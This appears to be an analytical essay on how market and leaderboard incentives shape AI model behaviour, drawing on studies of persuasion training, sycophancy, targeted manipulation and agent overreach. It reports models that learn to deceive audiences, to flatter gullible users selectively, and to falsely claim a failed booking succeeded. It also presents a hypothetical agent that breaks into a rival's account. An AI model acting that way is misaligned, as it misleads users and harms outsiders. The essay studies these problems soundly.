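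Spending data from OpenRouter and Vercel are relevant to the prediction about price, but the predictions about speed, confidence and refusals rest mainly on reasoning about buyers' interests.

Buyers want reliability as much as a low price, but they can measure price far more precisely. If one model fails on 1 per cent of jobs and another on 2 per cent, a customer would need to run about 2,300 jobs on each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large bank might do that in a morning, but a small firm may never do it and would choose the cheaper model.

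Wrongly refusing a request harms different people than wrongly granting one. A chemistry teacher loses time when a model refuses a legitimate question about poisons. If a laxer model helps a poisoner, the harm falls on a victim who had no part in the sale. Individual customers therefore push mainly against strictness, though a company that puts a chatbot on its public website may want a stricter model to avoid embarrassment.

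### Winning over an audience

Persuasive AI often benefits the buyer and harms the audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

El and Zou trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who compared the versions and explained their choices. One training method taught the model to write more like the version that most of the 20 preferred. A second method also taught it to predict their explanations.

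When a majority of 20 people chooses between two versions, one that 11 prefer counts as much as one that all 20 prefer, so a divided audience becomes a single target. Majority choice also amplifies slight preferences. If each person independently has a 55 per cent chance of preferring a version, the majority will prefer it about 67 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

Training generally made the messages more popular. In contests against the untrained models, the trained ones won between 50.1 and 57.5 per cent. GPT-4o also checked all the messages for harmful content, using five tests. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version. El and Zou count this as 9 of 10 cases, because they combine the two training methods. Some of the rates were:

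| Harmful content | Before training | Trained on preferred version | Trained on comments too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, populism in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Qwen, disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, disinformation on social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

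Some large percentage increases start from very low rates. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent with the first training method, but only from roughly 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. The same model won only 50.08 per cent of its sales contests, so the audience hardly rewarded the change. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is a more convincing increase.

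The paper's summary reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama. The method that increased sales by 6.3 per cent raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. On social media, Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by up to 29 per cent, so a model can become more popular without becoming more misleading.

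The results also depended on how the audience was described. When El and Zou described people by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by biography, harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation still rose in every case, but encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell in three of four. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to most groups, while the appeal of other tactics depends on a person's outlook and experience. If so, a mixed audience most consistently rewards the tactics with the widest appeal, much as mixed buyers reward what their demands have in common.

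El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), more than chance would explain, so its persuasiveness carried over from simulated shoppers to real ones. The test does not show that people reward deception, because GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the trained model's pitches as misleading.

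Shoppers would also struggle to punish some of these fabrications. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. A shopper might discover the truth only after paying, and might then blame the shop, not knowing that an AI wrote the pitch. El and Zou expect real users to penalise some fabrications because users can draw on outside knowledge, but leave training on real people's feedback to future work.

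### Flattery when users differ

Sycophancy is an AI model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging rash decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which may have weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. People who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

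Users therefore rewarded flattery when they judged a single answer, but objected to it after seeing many answers, including ones addressed to other people. The withdrawal came too quickly for lost subscriptions to have forced it, but OpenAI may have expected to lose customers if it did nothing.

Later experiments support the idea that people reward flattery without recognising it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. People rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that model again, but the answers made them less willing to repair the relationship. This also harmed the other person in the conflict, who had no say in the choice of model. In another 2025 study, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported that people preferred chatbots that agreed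 with their political views and regarded those chatbots as unbiased.

Even if most users dislike flattery, a model can keep flattering the rest by treating users differently, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as a temptation to take drugs.

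Most of these users seemed independent and rated the chatbot's answers sensibly. A minority seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged the harmful desire. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model learned this without being told outright that those users were gullible.

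Suppose flattery gains a model one point from each of 2 users and loses it one point from each of 98. A model that must treat everyone alike loses 96 points by flattering, but one that can tell users apart gains 2 points by flattering only those who like it. In the earlier example of 100 buyers, individual tastes added up to a pull of only about 10. If each buyer gets a separate version, each taste has its full effect on that buyer's version. Personalisation can therefore prevent the cancelling that both the dilution and concentration arguments assume.

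A model that knows nothing about the person rating it cannot target them in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so training on their ratings encourages only the tricks that work on average. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to persuade raters that wrong answers were right. So raters who cannot check an answer may reward answers that sound confident, even if all the raters want accuracy.

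In a ticket-booking setting, the tool failed, but users could not see the error. They tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

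The chatbot flattered users differently on politics. It inferred their views from their questions and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were. Conservatives and progressives want opposite slants, so a single answer for everyone would disappoint at least one group. A chatbot that adapts to each user can please both, possibly without either group noticing what it tells the other.

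These experiments used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. A traveller whose flight does not exist would probably stop using the chatbot, but training that rewards only the first few messages does not penalise the chatbot for that. The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted flattery, but weaker evidence of how often commercial products flatter users this way.

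### One ranking for many tastes

A public leaderboard does not let developers serve each taste separately, because it gives them one ranking to climb. The best-known one, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023. Anyone can submit a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into one score per model, such that model A should beat model B with probability

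1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the higher-ranked model 64 per cent of the time.

Suppose 60 per cent of voters like cheerful answers full of bullet points, 40 per cent dislike them, and the models are otherwise equal. A developer that adopts this style wins 60 per cent of the votes and gains about 70 points, so its rivals have reason to copy it. Once every developer has adopted the style, nobody leads and the 40 per cent have no model whose style they like. In an ordinary market, a developer could sell plain answers to those customers, but on the leaderboard it would come last.

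A leaderboard can also produce the kind of escalation seen in self-play, because each model's rank depends on its rivals. But it rewards whatever voters like, and a casual user's vote counts as much as that of a company that spends millions on AI. Paying customers can ignore the ranking, though it may still influence which models they try.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 243 models and about 2 million votes on Chatbot Arena. They found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

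A developer that produces several variants and keeps the one voters like best is selecting for voters' approval. The variants can differ in manner even if they are equally capable. This method may also explain some rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini regained the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that one developer could hardly build two leading models in a week unless it was testing several at once.

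Choosing the best of many versions also rewards luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. With a margin of error of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would remove this gain, but not an advantage that comes from a manner voters prefer.

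Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 38-point gap corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of votes, and the two margins of error overlap. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their estimates are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain.

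A training experiment gives better evidence that the leaderboard rewards its own set of traits. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures of Chatbot Arena data and other examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model gained little on other tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already warned that models might become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena.

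Critics have questioned how much this proves. ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so a gain there is only indirect evidence of what human voters would prefer. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the findings and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version its users like best. LMArena thus implicitly accepts that private testing selects for voters' approval, and the disagreement is partly about whether this approval is a good measure of what other users need.

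### When rivals' biases cancel

Competition can also correct developers' biases, even if no developer wants exactly what its customers want. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a doctor who consults AI models made or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

Suppose there are two companies, A and B, and the doctor uses A's assistant. It recommends A's drug too often, so patients' results score 0.7 instead of a possible 1. The bias adds 0.3 to A's payoff and takes 0.3 from B's, so A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.4. If B offers an honest assistant, the doctor switches to it, patients' results rise to 1 and the bias disappears. B's payoff then rises to 1.0, so B has good reason to be honest.

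The argument works because the companies' biases cancel out, so the average of their payoffs equals the doctor's own goal. Whenever the doctor does badly, at least one company would therefore gain by offering something better. More generally, Collina and colleagues require that some weighted combination of the providers' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's goal. If that combination is off by at most ε, a user who picks the best single provider ends up within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model could offer.

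The guarantee fails when all providers share a bias. Suppose both companies gain 0.3 from unnecessary treatment, and the doctor's results again score 0.7. Each company then has a payoff of 1.0, and offering an honest assistant would not raise it. Political slant may resemble the first case if developers lean in different directions, while flattery may resemble the second if every developer profits when users chat for longer.

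The model leaves out the money a developer earns by winning a customer. That income would strengthen the incentive to offer whatever the customer can recognise as better, but also the incentive to flatter customers who mistake flattery for a better answer. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how useful each model would be and draws the right conclusions from what it tells them.

Researchers tested whether a combination of imperfect models can match a person's goals better than any one model. In one test, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate films using 100 variations of a prompt, and compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The best weighted combination had an error about 75 per cent lower than that of the best single variation. But the variations all came from one model, so their biases may have cancelled more easily than the biases of companies with commercial interests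 would. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's survey answers better than any single model.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the theory to mixed markets, where many users have different goals. They find that personalisation can decide the outcome. Suppose two companies both know something that would help two customers, Alice and Ben. Company 1 gains 1 if Alice learns it and 2 if Ben does not. Company 2 gains 1 if Ben learns it and 2 if Alice does not.

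If each company must offer the same model to everyone, both have reason to say nothing, because silence gives each a payoff of 2 and informing both customers gives each only 1. If the companies can treat customers differently, company 1 informs Alice and company 2 informs Ben. Personalisation makes both customers better off, but each company's payoff falls from 2 to 1 because neither can stop its rival from informing the other customer.

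Collina and colleagues prove this for any number of users under two main conditions, which only some of the providers need to meet. Each such provider's interest in one user must be separable from its interest in the others, and some weighted combination of these providers' interests in each user must come close to that user's own goal. Every user then does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has the information those providers share. A new user with unusual goals does not weaken the guarantee for existing users.

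When everyone uses a single model, the condition is stronger. Some providers' goals must be combinations of users' goals, with every user represented. This is not always sufficient, but it is if a provider can reveal everything it knows. With a single model, a new user can stop the result from holding for existing users, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to keep it from the new user. Open-weight models and anonymous access to a company's model are closest to this case.

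The researchers tested these conditions using survey answers from American demographic groups and from language models. The models fitted the weaker condition better, with errors about 30 to 40 per cent larger for the stronger one. Using two or three models instead of one greatly improved the fit to the stronger condition across all groups. Of the political groups, the very conservative one was the hardest to match. The models were not competing for these groups as customers, so the comparison tests whether the conditions hold, not whether competition has the predicted effect.

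Personalisation helped users in this theory but harmed some in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Users in the theory choose a provider after learning how well it serves them, whereas those in the experiments rate an answer before they know its consequences. A personalised investment adviser could therefore help a client who checks returns and fees but exploit one who only notices whether it sounds encouraging.

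### Who selects against overreach?

An agent oversteps when it does something its user has not authorised, such as deleting files outside the folder it was asked to tidy. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The public had no chance to reject this model because OpenAI's own tests came first. In terms of Price's equation, the decision affected which successor a developer passes on, not which available model customers choose. OpenAI may still have had customers in mind, since many businesses would avoid an agent that exceeds its permissions. The decision is also consistent with fear of lawsuits, new regulation or the harm itself.

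Developers are also better placed than customers to find rare failures. If an agent oversteps once in 1,000 tasks, a customer who gives it 50 tasks a month has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing this in a given month. A developer that runs 10,000 tests should see it about ten times. The developer can also investigate before release whether the agent misread an instruction or has an instrumental drive, which makes no difference to a customer who has lost data.

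Customers may even reward overreach when it harms somebody else. Suppose a shop asks an agent for a rival's wholesale prices, and the agent gets them by guessing the password to the rival's account. The shop gets a useful report and may never ask where the figures came from. An agent that stops and says it cannot find the prices looks less capable. Customers would probably avoid an agent that deletes their own records, but outsiders depend on developers' tests, the law or customers who care how the work gets done to protect them.

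Developers' tests protect outsiders only from harms the developers look for. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini because the material concerned elections. They found no comparable limits on training models to sell products or attract attention. Tests can also miss behaviour that depends on the user. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model Williams and colleagues trained scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

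A developer that holds back a model also risks losing customers to a rival with looser standards. If customers valued restraint in agents, they would stay, and the market would reward the same behavior the developer tests for. Finding out whether they do would require buyers to choose between two equally capable agents at the same price, knowing how often each one oversteps. Developers could make that comparison possible by publishing their test results, including those for models they decide not to release.
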